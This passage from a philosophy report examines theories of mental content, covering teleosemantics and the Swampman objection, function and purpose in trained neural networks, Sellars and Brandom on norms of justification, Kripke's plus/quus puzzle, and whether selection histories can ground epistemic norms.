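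The word "accurately" causes some difficulty. If 95 out of 100 eagle calls are false alarms, selection has made the vervets' call good for surviving eagles, but not accurate in any ordinary sense. Millikan and Papineau can allow for this, because they require only that the call's benefits came from the cases in which there was an eagle. The general form likewise has to be read as saying that accuracy explains success, not that selection maximizes accuracy.

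Lies are also a difficult case for explaining content by a history of selection. A liar chooses a sentence to produce a false belief, yet the sentence keeps its usual meaning, or it would not be a lie. That meaning must come from a longer history, in which many other speakers used the words to tell each other the truth and corrected people who misused them.

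## Could a state without that history still represent?

If content depends on a history of selection, two creatures could be physically identical even though only one of them represents anything. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known example in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson's body as he stands in a swamp and, by pure coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a change. As an argument against historical theories of content, the case runs like this:

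1. At the moment he forms, Swampman is a physical duplicate of a thinking person, but no process of selection, learning or design has shaped any part of him.
2. On a historical theory, a state has content only if such a process gave a function to the state, or to the mechanism that makes or uses it.
3. So if a historical theory is true, none of Swampman's states has content at that moment.
4. Some of Swampman's states do have content at that moment.
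5. So historical theories are false.

Premise 4 does not require Swampman to remember Davidson's friends, whom he has never met. Steve Petersen discusses a better example in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, written with Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth. Swampman has never encountered coffee, so it is a little odd to suppose he is thinking about coffee when he asks for some. But when he says the swamp smells terrible, he does seem to be thinking about the swamp.

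### Denying that Swampman thinks

Davidson himself held that Swampman would have no thoughts until he had acquired a suitable past, and many teleosemanticists also reject premise 4. They agree that Swampman's brain has the same chemistry as Davidson's and moves his body in the same ways, but deny that its states are true or false. Karen Neander attributed the contrary intuition to habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye comes from selection or design, so people assume that such an organ has a function, even in an invented case where it arose by accident.

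This denial is harder to accept when we consider experience. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, a tomato that gives Davidson a sensation of red would also give Swampman one. It would then seem to Swampman that something red is in front of him, which looks like a state with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists can reply either that experience also depends on history or that a creature can have experiences without having any states that are about anything.

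Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student in London, asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople if they have no thoughts. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, recalls answering at first that they might still be conscious. But most people believe that cows are conscious and eat them anyway. On the usual view, killing a person is worse because people make plans and form relationships, which requires beliefs and desires. The objection led Papineau to look for a reply that did not require overriding the intuition that Swamppeople have thoughts.

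Millikan's *On Swampkinds* gives a different reason for denying that Swampman's states have content. Humans are a kind held together by common descent, so what we know about them gives us no grounds for expectations about Swampman, and any that came true would do so by accident. Shea replies that humans are also physical objects, and that we can predict how Swampman would fall off a cliff because having weight does not depend on ancestry. Millikan therefore needs a further reason to think that having content, unlike having weight, does depend on ancestry.

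### The comparison with water

Papineau himself replies that premise 4 may be true but does not matter. The everyday word "water" picks out whatever is colorless, tasteless and drinkable, and chemists discovered that H2O fits this description. A thirsty traveler on an alien planet might be glad to find some other drinkable compound that looks and tastes the same, but this would be no evidence against the chemists. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a similar discovery about beliefs and desires. In the actual world, the states that play the everyday role of beliefs have a history of selection. It does not matter that something else could play that role in an imaginary world. On this view, premise 2 applies only to actual creatures, so the argument fails.

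The reply also accounts for what people care about. Suppose a brain implant forms by chance in a laboratory overnight, and a surgeon who doesn't know its origin uses it to restore a patient's ability to form certain beliefs. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant had no history. Papineau agrees, because patients care whether something plays the role of belief, just as the traveler cares whether the liquid is drinkable.

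Papineau accepts that teleosemantics would be false if there were plenty of real Swamppeople. In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) tries to rebuild the objection without a fictitious creature. Peter Schulte objects that teleosemanticists cannot concede even the possibility of a Swampman with beliefs. If Swampman could have beliefs without the history, then having a belief does not consist in having that history. Schulte's objection seems right to me as applied to this report's question, but a narrower claim survives it.

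 All actual believers may have a history of selection, even if that history is not what makes them believers.

### Content that arrives with feedback

Shea accepts that an accidental duplicate of a simple system has no content at first, and argues that there is nothing yet for content to explain. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop throws together a small robot that rolls along the bench and always stops at the same point. Another accident then alters it so that it always stops somewhere else. We could say the robot now misjudges its position and misses its target, or that it has a new target and reaches it. Nothing about the robot favors either description. But if the robot had been recharging from a power source at the first point, reaching that point helps explain why it is still running, so stopping elsewhere counts as a failure.

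Two other accidental systems show why present abilities are not enough to determine what counts as success. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side of them, so the objects glance off its hand. If success were whatever a system reliably brings about, Misser's misses would count as successes. No system could reliably go wrong, either, yet a guided missile that misrepresents its own location can land a kilometer north of its target every time.

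On this theory, Swampman's simpler states would acquire content soon after he began to learn from feedback. A theory that relied on evolution alone would imply that his states never acquire content. Shea leaves open whether Swampman's conscious thoughts have content from the start, because the theory covers only simpler states. Landau and Keren give the same reply for large language models, which learned but did not evolve.

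One way to avoid history altogether is to appeal to possible benefits. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Catching food would benefit Catcher, but missing it would not benefit Misser. Shea objects that almost any behavior would be beneficial in some circumstances. Misser's habit, for example, would be useful if the objects were red-hot. The natural solution is to count only the circumstances in which the creature's ancestors lived, but then function depends on history again, and Swampman has no ancestors.

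Suppose a newly formed monkey grasps its first grape because a state in its brain matches the grape's position, and later grasps its hundredth for the same reason. Shea's own theory has the odd consequence that only the later state has content. Shea can consistently reply that the first grasp was not yet a success, but that will not persuade anyone who thinks the monkey wanted the grape.

### Historical and structural optimization

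In its general form, teleosemantics holds that a symbol means whatever it has been optimized to reflect. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if some process, such as natural selection or a person's work, shaped it toward an end. It is structurally optimized if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves that end, whatever its history. Swampman's thoughts are structurally but not historically optimized to fit the world.

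The structural reading gives Swampman thoughts, but it also gives meaning to some accidents. Gas molecules pass through a vast number of arrangements, and somewhere in the universe some of them will briefly spell "1+1=2". Assuming that somebody arranged them doesn't help predict gas in general, but it predicts that patch at that moment very well, so the pattern would mean that one plus one is two. Demski treats this as a choice between two unwelcome results, denying that Swampman has thoughts or accepting that the gas pattern has meaning. Those who prefer the historical reading can add that Swampman's brain will itself start to optimize his thoughts as he looks around, whereas the gas pattern falls apart at once.

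James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's post, proposes that a state has content if one working mechanism produces it and another uses it in the right way, even if neither has a history. This includes Swampman, who has such mechanisms, and excludes the gas, which does not. Diacoumis admits that without a history there may be many candidates for the consumer, the mechanism that uses the state. Another problem is that Catcher and Misser both have a producer and a consumer, so we can't use the condition to decide whether Misser's states are wrong. The condition is more useful for deciding which systems represent than for deciding what they represent.

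### Purpose as the shortest description

Kumar, Petersen and Wentworth look for a more exact account of what it is for a thing to have a purpose now, however it arose. Wentworth's proposal is about the shortest computer program that would generate a full description of the thing. Sometimes that program has this form:

argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

The program finds whichever x scores highest on some objective while meeting certain constraints. If a program like this is much shorter than any other kind of program that describes a thing, the thing is well modeled as optimized for that objective. For example, a pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together into a perfect sphere has the purpose of fitting together, even if the sea put it there. As the pieces drift apart, the difference in length between the maximizing program and the others shrinks.

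Suppose a van makes 20 deliveries. Specifying one of the 20! possible orders takes about 61 bits. If the van takes the shortest route and we already have a map, an instruction to find the shortest route might take only 30 bits. Without the map, we would also have to specify the distances between the stops, which would take far more than the 31 bits we saved. A plain list of the stops in order would then be the shortest description, so the route would have no purpose.

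So whether a thing has a purpose depends on what the describer already knows and on the programming language. Wentworth can't drop the background knowledge, because physicists can express the laws of physics as a kind of optimization, and without that knowledge every rock would have a purpose. Only the saving beyond what the background knowledge already provides counts. Kumar welcomes this, since the size of the saving is objective once we fix a starting point. But a theory of representation needs a standard of error that holds without an outside interpreter, and here somebody has to supply the starting point.

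The proposal also has trouble with the disjunction problem. If we describe the supposed horse detector as picking out horses, we have to list 5 missed horses and 30 false alarms from its 1,000 test images, which takes about 212 bits. If we describe it as picking out *horse or cow at night*, we list only 15 misses, which takes about 66 bits. The second description is shorter unless adding "or cow at night" takes nearly 150 bits, so the false alarms again no longer count as errors. Including the training data in what we describe might reverse this result, but the training data are part of the unit's history.

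### Networks that can actually be built

Papineau agrees that a theory must fit actual cases, and these include networks with unusual histories, since engineers can build them. Such networks also suggest another theory. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that content in AI systems depends on "deployment functions", which come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A part's function is whatever it does that contributes to that use, even if nobody knows how the part works. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures. The paper argues that forming these structures was the minerals' function, although the Romans knew nothing about them.

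The table applies each theory to four cases. Most of these verdicts follow from the theories, but the theories' proponents have not stated them.

| Theory | Exact copy of a horse detector | Network trained to imitate it | Edge detector written by hand | Horse detector used to count cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Same content as the original | Agreement with the original, or horses if people kept it for finding them | Edges, derived from the programmer's aim | Horses, until the new use has a history |
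| Task functions | Same content, through copying or design | Same two candidates | Edges, derived from design | Horses from training, cows from the new use |
| Working producer and consumer | Same content, if similar mechanisms use it | Depends on its present mechanisms | Edges, if another mechanism uses it | Perhaps cows, because the consumer is new |
| Shortest description | Same purpose, for most describers | Agreement with the original, if the describer has it | No purpose, if it is shorter to list the weights | Horses |
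| Deployment | Whatever people use the copy for | Horses, if people use it to find them | Edges, if people use it to find them | Cows |

An exact copy is not much like Swampman, because its weights match the original's as a result of copying, and Millikan's definition of function allows for copies. A disk fault that happened to write the same weights would be a real Swampman, but nobody expects to find one. The shortest-description theory gives a strange result for someone who already has the original file. The shortest description of the copy is then "the same as that file", and using a maximizing program to describe it would not make the description any shorter.

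The imitating network is a harder case. If the original mistakes some cows for horses, training will reward the new network for making the same mistakes. Its responses to those cows are successes if its function is to agree with the original, and errors if its function is to find horses. Shea discusses people who pick up a behavior just by watching others. The behavior can still have a function if it spread through their group because of what it achieved. But the imitating network did get feedback, which measured its agreement with the original, so it is harder to say that its function is to find horses.

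A programmer can write a simple edge detector with nine weights, using −1, 0 and 1 in each of three rows. Its output is high where an image gets brighter from left to right. Listing the weights is probably shorter than stating any objective, so by Wentworth's test the detector has no purpose, even though a person made it for one. Papineau notes that a designed implant would have a selectional history of a sort, through the beliefs and desires of the technician who made it. These weights have the same sort of history through their programmer.

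That makes the detector's purpose derived, but a derived purpose need not depend on an interpreter. A comment on Demski's post distinguishes original purpose, which no other purpose brought about, from intrinsic purpose, which does not depend on anybody's interpretation. If a programmer gives a robot the edge detector to help it avoid walls, the detector's purpose comes from the programmer, so it is not original. It could still be intrinsic, since the robot will hit a wall when the detector is wrong, whether or not anybody is watching.

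Deployment functions are less independent of people. Suppose a farmer uses the horse detector to count cows at night in a field with no horses. When the unit fires for a cow, it is wrong by the standard of its training but right by the standard of its use. If the farmer sells the network to a stable, the unit's content changes although none of the network's weights do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defends this dependence on use, because researchers who look inside networks usually want to explain how well they do the tasks people now give them. That is a good reason to care about deployment functions, but content that changes with the owner does not belong to the network's states independently of outside interpreters.

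The history remains useful even for practical purposes. Papineau gives the analogy of a bicycle that somebody now uses as a spinning wheel. Knowing that it was built as a bicycle helps explain why it spins cotton badly in certain ways. Similarly, a farmer who knows that the network learned to detect horses can predict that it will miscount if a horse gets into the field.

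## Could content be fixed by what would justify a state?

Teleosemantics takes its standard of error from the history of a mechanism, whereas normative theories of content take it from reasons. On a normative theory, a farmer who says that there is a horse in the far field means *horse* because of what would count for the claim, such as a whinny, and what would count against it, such as a pair of horns. A norm of justification is a standard for assessing a state by such reasons. An explanation of origin gives the causes that produced or preserved the state.

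### Why causes do not justify

Suppose a physiologist traces the effects of light from the field through the farmer's eye and brain to the word "horse". This explains why the farmer said it, but doesn't show whether the farmer had good reason to. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it. Sellars thought that defining knowledge purely in terms of behavior or experience repeats the mistake of defining "good" in purely descriptive terms.

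The main target of these lectures was the view that knowledge of the world rests on sensory experiences that need no support. According to Sellars, that view combines three claims:

1. Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
2. The ability to sense red patches is unlearned.
3. The ability to know that something is so, for example that a patch is red, is learned.

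The first two claims imply that a newborn baby looking at a red patch knows that it is red, which contradicts the third. The easiest claim to give up is the first. A baby can then have a sensation of red without thereby knowing anything, though such sensations may be necessary for anyone to learn about colors. A sensation can't be a reason for a belief because it is a response to a thing, and a reason must have the form *this is so* for anything to follow from it. Sellars used the term "Myth of the Given" for the idea that some experiences justify themselves and can therefore justify beliefs.

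A teleosemanticist could reject the third claim instead. If a frog's state can mean *fly here* without any learning, then some states of the form *this is so* are innate. The three claims are therefore a problem mainly for philosophers who think that all classification is learned. But even if the frog's state is true, the frog may have no reason to believe it.

Perhaps reliability is enough to justify a state. A thermometer's readings are worth trusting because they vary with the temperature, and a person's reports of green things might be worth trusting for the same reason. Sellars agrees that a report has authority only if other people can infer from it that something green is there, but he adds that the speaker must recognize this authority. When Jones says "This is green", he expresses knowledge only if he knows that his saying so, in good light, is a reliable sign of something green.

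This seems to lead to a regress, because Jones would need earlier observations to learn that his reports are reliable, and those observations would need the same backing. Sellars replies that Jones must have the general knowledge *now*. As evidence, he can use his memories of saying "green" in front of green things as a child, even though he didn't know then that they were green. This stops the regress, but the requirement is still very demanding, and philosophers who think a reliable belief can be knowledge without such reflection reject it.

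A state can have content without being knowledge, so these arguments do not yet give a theory of content. Sellars comes closer to one in his remarks on meaning. He takes "'Rot' means red" to mean that "rot" has the same role in German as "red" has in English, and he treats "'Und' means *and*" the same way. He does not read the first sentence as reporting a relation between a word and a color, because the second has the same form and there is no object in the world for "und" to stand for. "Rot" would not have its role if German speakers didn't respond to red things with it, but responding to red things is only part of that role.

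### Commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom, a colleague of Sellars, turned this idea into a general theory. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he imagines a wand that lights up whenever it is pointed at something "grivey". Doorknobs and cats are grivey, while window shades and dogs are not. Someone with the wand could sort things perfectly and still have no idea what they had found out, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. Similarly, colored stickers on boxes in an attic mean nothing to a helper until the helper learns that red is for boxes to throw out, green for those to keep and yellow for those that need more sorting.

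Brandom, an inferentialist, holds that the content of a claim depends on what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. The grounds for a claim do not fix its content by themselves. "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" are appropriate in the same circumstances, but only the first implies that lightning will not strike the speaker dead in the next minute.

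Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, explains these connections in terms of what people do when they make claims:

1. To make a claim is to undertake a commitment, much as making a promise is.
2. One commitment brings others with it. If all the yachts in the harbor are sloops, then someone who says that a certain yacht is in the harbor is committed to its being a sloop, whether or not she knows it.
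3. A speaker may or may not be entitled to a commitment. Entitlement can also pass from one claim to another without proof. A red sky at sunset entitles a sailor to expect good weather, although a falling barometer can cancel the entitlement.
4. Some commitments exclude entitlement to others. A man who says that he will work in his office all day tomorrow, and also that he will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon, has made both commitments and is entitled to neither.
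5. The participants keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game.

Suppose the farmer says that the shape in the far field is a horse. A neighbor then adds to the farmer's score a commitment to the shape being an animal, an entitlement to expect it to eat hay, and so on. The neighbor also removes any entitlement the farmer had to say that the field is empty. The content of the sentence is then roughly a function from any score to the score that results when somebody asserts the sentence.

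A competent speaker's claim stands by default, and other people may repeat it on the speaker's authority. But if the neighbor says that the animal has horns, and is entitled to say so, the farmer has to respond with reasons or lose the authority to pass the original claim on.

Some of these relations follow from others. On Brandom's definition, p entails q in virtue of incompatibilities if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. For example, everything incompatible with being a vertebrate is also incompatible with being a mammal, so being a mammal entails being a vertebrate. The reverse does not hold, because nothing can be both a reptile and a mammal, yet every reptile is a vertebrate. When p entails q in this way, commitment to p brings commitment to q. To challenge q is to assert something incompatible with it, which is then also incompatible with p, so every challenge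 to q is a challenge to p. Anyone committed to p has to defend it against those challenges, and so has to defend q and is committed to q as well.

Because these are relations among commitments rather than causes, the theory can make sense of inconsistent beliefs. If we identify a belief by the behavior it causes, it is hard to see how one person could have two beliefs that cause incompatible behavior, since nobody can do both things at once. But a person can have conflicting commitments, as the example of the man with the office and the airport shows.

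### The parrot

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A person standing next to it also says "That's red", and the two are equally accurate over hundreds of objects. No measure of correlation between their sounds and the colors would distinguish them. According to Brandom, however, only the person has described anything. If both of them respond to a raspberry, the person takes on commitments that the parrot does not:

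- that the raspberry is colored
- that it is not green all over
- that it is ripe, given that it is a raspberry, and so ready to eat
- that other people may repeat the claim on the speaker's word
- that the speaker will give a reason if somebody challenges the claim, for example by pointing out that the lamp is red

The parrot's squawk, like a photocell's signal, is evidence that something red is nearby only because it reliably goes with red things. The person's words are evidence of this kind too, but the listener can also use what the person claims as a premise.

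Brandom reads Sellars as holding that an observation still involves a reliable response to the world, along with a place in reasoning. Unlike the person, the parrot has only the response. Brandom adds that it makes no difference whether the response is learned or innate. Here he disagrees directly with Dretske, for whom reward can give a rat's brain state the function of indicating a lamp. For Brandom, the reward would produce a better label, and teaching the rat to respond to more complicated combinations of features would produce only a compound one.

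### What the claim is about

A theory built on relations between claims can also address what the claims are about. Brandom discusses a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that an infection is due to *E. coli*. If so, the bacteria should not keep a certain violet stain, but under the microscope they are purple. She now has two incompatible commitments, one from inference and one from observation. According to the theory, she must revise something and is entitled to neither commitment until she does, but the theory doesn't determine what to revise. Perhaps the symptoms were not as described, or she applied the stain badly.

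Whether the microbiologist's claim is correct depends on the bacterium, not on what she or her colleagues expected. According to normative theories of aboutness, treating a claim as being about something means letting that thing set the standard for whether the claim is correct. Suppose a farmer believes that a shape in the far field is a horse, but it is the neighbor's cow. The neighbor can say, "The farmer believes *of my cow* that it is a horse." The farmer would never describe the belief that way, but the neighbor's words identify the animal whose features determine whether the belief is true.

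This gives a new answer to the disjunction problem. If an animal is a cow, the claim that it is a horse must be false, but the claim that it is a horse *or a cow at night* could still be true. So if the farmer ought to withdraw the claim on learning that the animal is a cow, the claim meant *horse*, no matter how often cows have prompted it. The theory needs the word "ought" because if it referred only to what the farmer would withdraw, a stubborn farmer who never withdrew anything would never be wrong. Saul Kripke's argument concerns whether facts about behavior could ever replace the "ought".

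### Plus and quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument that Kripke found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, without claiming that Wittgenstein would have accepted this version. Imagine someone who has never added a number larger than 56. Asked for 68 + 57, this person says 125. A skeptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition, with ⊕ as the sign for quus:

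x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer for all 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so even if the person has worked through every pair, their past answers fit both functions equally well. The skeptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. The skeptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses, also grants the person a perfect memory.

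The person may remember a rule for adding x and y, which is to count out x marbles, count out y more, put them together and count the whole heap. But the skeptic can say that by "count" the person meant *quount*, which agrees with counting for small heaps and gives 5 for larger ones. Any further rule for interpreting "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way. The problem also affects words outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to tables everywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, where it applies to chairs. Someone who has never been there has used "table" in a way that fits both meanings.

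The obvious response is that the person would have said 125 if asked, so they were disposed to add rather than quadd. Kripke raises three difficulties for this response, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. First, dispositions are finite as well. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before they finished reading them, and the skeptic can define a function that differs from addition only for those numbers. We might say that the person would give the sum if they had a much larger brain and lived long enough, but nobody knows what such a person would say. We can't stipulate that they would carry out their intention to add, because the skeptic is asking whether they intend to add.

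Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone always answers 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". We would like to say that they mean addition by "+" but do it badly. If their dispositions determine what they mean, however, they mean some other function and compute it perfectly, so their errors no longer count as errors, as in the disjunction problem.

Third, a disposition concerns what someone *will* say, whereas meaning plus by "plus" seems to determine what they *should* say. Kripke thought nearly all objections to the dispositional account reduce to this one.

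Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, describes when people may say that someone means plus, and gives up the search for a fact that makes this true. We may say that a child means plus by "plus" once the child's answers agree with ours in enough cases, and we may withdraw this if the child starts answering 5. On this view, meaning requires a community, because a person alone has nobody to agree with.

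Philosophers have not agreed on a better answer in the four decades since. Verheggen describes several recent proposals. James Shaw argues that the person meant addition because addition is the most regular way of continuing their past answers. This seems a natural response to the answer 5, but Shaw does not try to explain why the person *ought* to continue in the regular way. Henry Jackman thinks Kripke was wrong to tie each word to its own dispositions. If we interpret all of a person's dispositions together, we can count some of them as dispositions to make mistakes. For example, someone who answers 10 to "6 + 5" may change the answer after counting on their fingers. Hannah Ginsborg holds that people can know that 125 is the right way to go on from their earlier answers without first knowing what they meant by "plus". Alexander Miller objects that this does not answer the skeptic.

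*Making Meaning* (Reinikainen 2024) examines attempts to save the dispositional theory and concludes that nobody has solved the problem of finite dispositions directly. A normative theorist can avoid the problem by denying that the correct answer is derived from behavior. On Brandom's theory, for instance, an adult English speaker who uses "plus" is thereby committed to answering 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. The skeptic can still ask what makes the speaker committed to 125 rather than 5. So the problem of finite dispositions is serious for theories that derive correctness from dispositions, but it doesn't by itself show that a theory based on norms is true.

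### Animals, infants and communities

Frogs and babies do not give reasons, yet they seem to represent things. Brandom does not think the word "concept" is worth arguing over, and lets others apply it to the ways animals and infants classify things. His condition is that they do not treat these classifications as descriptions, from which further claims follow. This position is consistent, but it limits inferentialism to explaining the content of claims and beliefs. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made no claim, yet its state still seems wrong in some sense about what is in front of it. Explaining that state would then take a different kind of theory.

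The line between the frog and the helper in the attic is also less clear than it looks. The stickers became informative because the helper could tell from them what to do, and Brandom counts practical consequences of this kind as enough for description. The frog's state also has a practical consequence, because it makes the frog snap. Brandom has to answer that the sticker makes it *appropriate* to throw the box out, while the frog's state merely causes the snap. A teleosemanticist could reply that the state's function is to produce snapping, so snapping is also appropriate in a legitimate sense.

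If correct use is whatever the community agrees on, then the many people who for centuries called whales fish could not have been wrong. Kripke's skeptic can also raise the original question about the whole community, because people will only ever do a finite number of sums. Wright (1984) similarly concludes that a community does no better than a solitary speaker at giving words an objective meaning.

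In Brandom's version of the theory, each scorekeeper, rather than the community, uses their own view of the facts to distinguish what speakers accept from what really follows from their claims. The woman who mentioned the yacht was committed to its being a sloop "whether she knows it or not", and the same would apply if nobody else in the harbor knew. Brandom gives the example of someone who generally trusts a friend's reports of red things but rejects one because of strange lighting that the friend doesn't know about. A scorekeeper can likewise reject a report that everyone else accepts, so each participant can make sense of the idea that everybody else is wrong. It is less clear what makes one scorekeeper's view of the facts the right one, and participants can check a view only by consulting another.

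### Getting from inference to the world

Someone could learn which sentences in a language follow from which without learning what any of them is about. If content is a matter of inference, speakers therefore seem to be in the same position as Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary. Brandom responds that linguistic practice includes perception and action as well as inference, and that these connect the whole system of claims to the world. For example, a red thing leads people to say "That's red", and a decision to close the door leads them to close it.

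Treating somebody as a reliable observer of red things means accepting the inference from "she says it is red" to "it is red", unless there is reason to doubt it. Whether people *should* accept this inference depends on whether red things cause her reports. Brandom's theory therefore needs causes, and he says explicitly that they are as essential to the content of observations as inference is.

This concession seems right, and it may help with the distality problem, which here is whether the farmer's claim is about the horse or the light coming from it. The farmer is committed to the animal having four legs and eating hay, and patterns of light do neither. The claim is causally linked to a whole chain of things, and the inferences pick out the one it is about, but only if the speaker has views about legs and hay.

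### Is meaning normative at all?

The best-known argument that meaning is normative starts from the premise that if "green" means green, then it is correct to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green. The conclusion is that a speaker who means green by "green" ought to apply the word to green things and nothing else. Paul Boghossian gave an argument of this kind in 1989, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes the long dispute that followed.

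One difficulty is that nobody can apply "green" to every green thing in the universe, and people presumably have no duty to do what they cannot. A weaker principle is that a speaker ought to apply "green" to something *only if* it is green. But this implies only that a speaker has no duty to call a red thing green, so doing so could still be permitted. Daniel Whiting avoids both problems by suggesting that a speaker *may* apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

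Critics of all these versions object that "correct" need not imply any "ought" or "may", because it can just sort uses of a word into true and false. If someone tells a burglar that the safe is behind the green door when it is behind the red one, the statement is false, but it does not follow that the speaker should have said something else. Normativists reply that the speaker did have a duty to use the word correctly, but that a more important duty outweighed it. Anandi Hattiangadi answers with a case in which neither the speaker nor the audience cares whether the statement is true. A real duty would remain even if nobody cared, and here there seems to be none. Whiting insists that the speaker still violates a duty, even if the violation is small. By this point the two sides seem to be reporting different intuitions about the word "correct".

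Allan Gibbard instead argues from disagreement that "meaning" is a normative term. Two philosophers can agree on every fact about a speaker's psychology, community and surroundings and still disagree about what the speaker means, just as people can agree on all the facts of a case and disagree about what is good. Baker replies in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning* that many ordinary terms allow such disagreement. Two people can know everything relevant about the Pope and still argue over whether he is a bachelor, but "bachelor" is not a normative term.

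Baker also tries a more demanding test, based on an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary visits cannibals who use the word "good" to praise and recommend, but apply it to enslaving rivals and collecting skulls. We naturally translate their word as "good" and conclude that they disagree with the missionary about what is good. If they had applied "red" to everything green, we would have concluded that their word meant something else. Baker finds that similar stories about the word "meaning" do not produce the distinctive reaction we have to "good". This weakens Gibbard's argument, but Baker accepts that meaning could be normative for some other reason.

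Much of this dispute matters less to a theory of representation than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can ask how someone could be disposed to make mistakes without claiming anything about what they ought to do. A theory of representation has to allow for false states, and a state can be false even if nobody has a duty to avoid it. The person who always gets 6 + 5 wrong is therefore a problem for dispositional theories whether or not meaning is normative.

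But the dispute does matter to Brandom, because Boghossian's argument would support only the claim that norms follow from what words mean. Brandom needs norms to *give* words their meaning, so they must be in force before any words have meaning. Reinikainen set out to defend Brandom's theory and ended up rejecting it, partly for this reason. If every claim needs a justification, the justifications must go round in a circle, go on forever or stop at a claim that has none. Brandom can say that they stop at claims people are entitled to by default because nobody has challenged them. Reinikainen does not accept that Brandom has a satisfactory answer. When people grant default entitlement, they may be creating a genuine norm, or their behavior may only be a regularity, which a history of selection might explain.

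## Can norms of justification be derived from a history of selection?

People usually accept a claim until somebody challenges it, and a history of selection could explain why. Groups that demanded proof of everything would have been slow to pass on warnings about floods or poisonous berries. But if someone asks whether it is reasonable to trust other people this much, an account of how the habit arose does not answer the question. The general charge is that an explanation of origin cannot supply a norm of justification:

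1. A history of selection consists of facts about what earlier states or mechanisms did, and which of them survived or spread.
2. To call a belief unjustified is to say that the thinker ought not to hold it on the available evidence.
3. Facts about what happened do not by themselves entail that anyone ought to believe anything.
4. So a history of selection does not by itself supply a norm of justification.

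This argument is not about content, so it is not yet an objection to teleosemantics. It becomes one if we add that norms of justification must apply to any state that has content. Brandom holds this about claims and beliefs. A teleosemanticist can either accept the argument and deny that content requires such norms, or reject it and try to show that selection supplies them.

### Three beliefs

A doctor gets a positive result from a test that is right 99 times in 100 for patients like this one, and concludes that the patient has measles. This result is wrong, so the doctor's belief is false, but the evidence supports it well.

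A stroke damaged a man's memory for dates. He now always believes it is Tuesday, and today he is right.

A walker believes that there is a snake nearby whenever the grass rustles, and today the wind is rustling it. Suppose that a snake causes 1 rustle in 50, that jumping back takes 1 unit of effort, and that a bite does 200 units of harm. Over 50 rustles, a walker who always jumps loses 50 units and one who never jumps loses 200, so selection would favor ancestors who always jumped. If they jumped because they believed there was a snake, selection favored a belief that is false 49 times in 50.

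| Belief | True? | Is the mechanism doing what selection kept it for? | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's: this is measles | No | Yes | Yes |
| The stroke patient's: it is Tuesday | Yes | No | No |
| The walker's: there is a snake | No | Yes | No |

The doctor's and the walker's beliefs are both false, and both come from mechanisms that work properly, but only the doctor's is justified. So justification must depend on something besides the truth of the belief and the proper working of the mechanism that produced it.

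The walker would be better designed to think only that there *might* be a snake, which is all the walker needs and which the evidence does support, but selection can only choose among the variants that turn up. In *Normativity and Judgement*, Papineau and Tanney (1999) debate where norms of belief come from, and Papineau suggests that people get most of their beliefs from "quick and dirty" processes. These worked well enough in the past but often mislead people now.

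A more promising reply is that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly working mechanism that selection favored *for producing true beliefs*. This gives the right verdict on all three, since selection favored the walker's mechanism for avoiding bites. But it does not explain why we should trust mechanisms selected for truth more than mechanisms selected for safety. We single out truth in the proposal because we already think beliefs should be true.

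Origins can still matter to justification. Some philosophers argue that natural selection shaped certain human values in a way that gives us reason to doubt them, and Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss what such arguments would mean for AI systems meant to share our values. Likewise, a walker who learns why rustles seem like snakes has a reason to stop believing there is a snake. But the history gives a reason only if we also accept that we should not rely on a process that would have produced the same belief whether or not it was true, and the history does not supply that principle.

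### Does function depend on human reasons?

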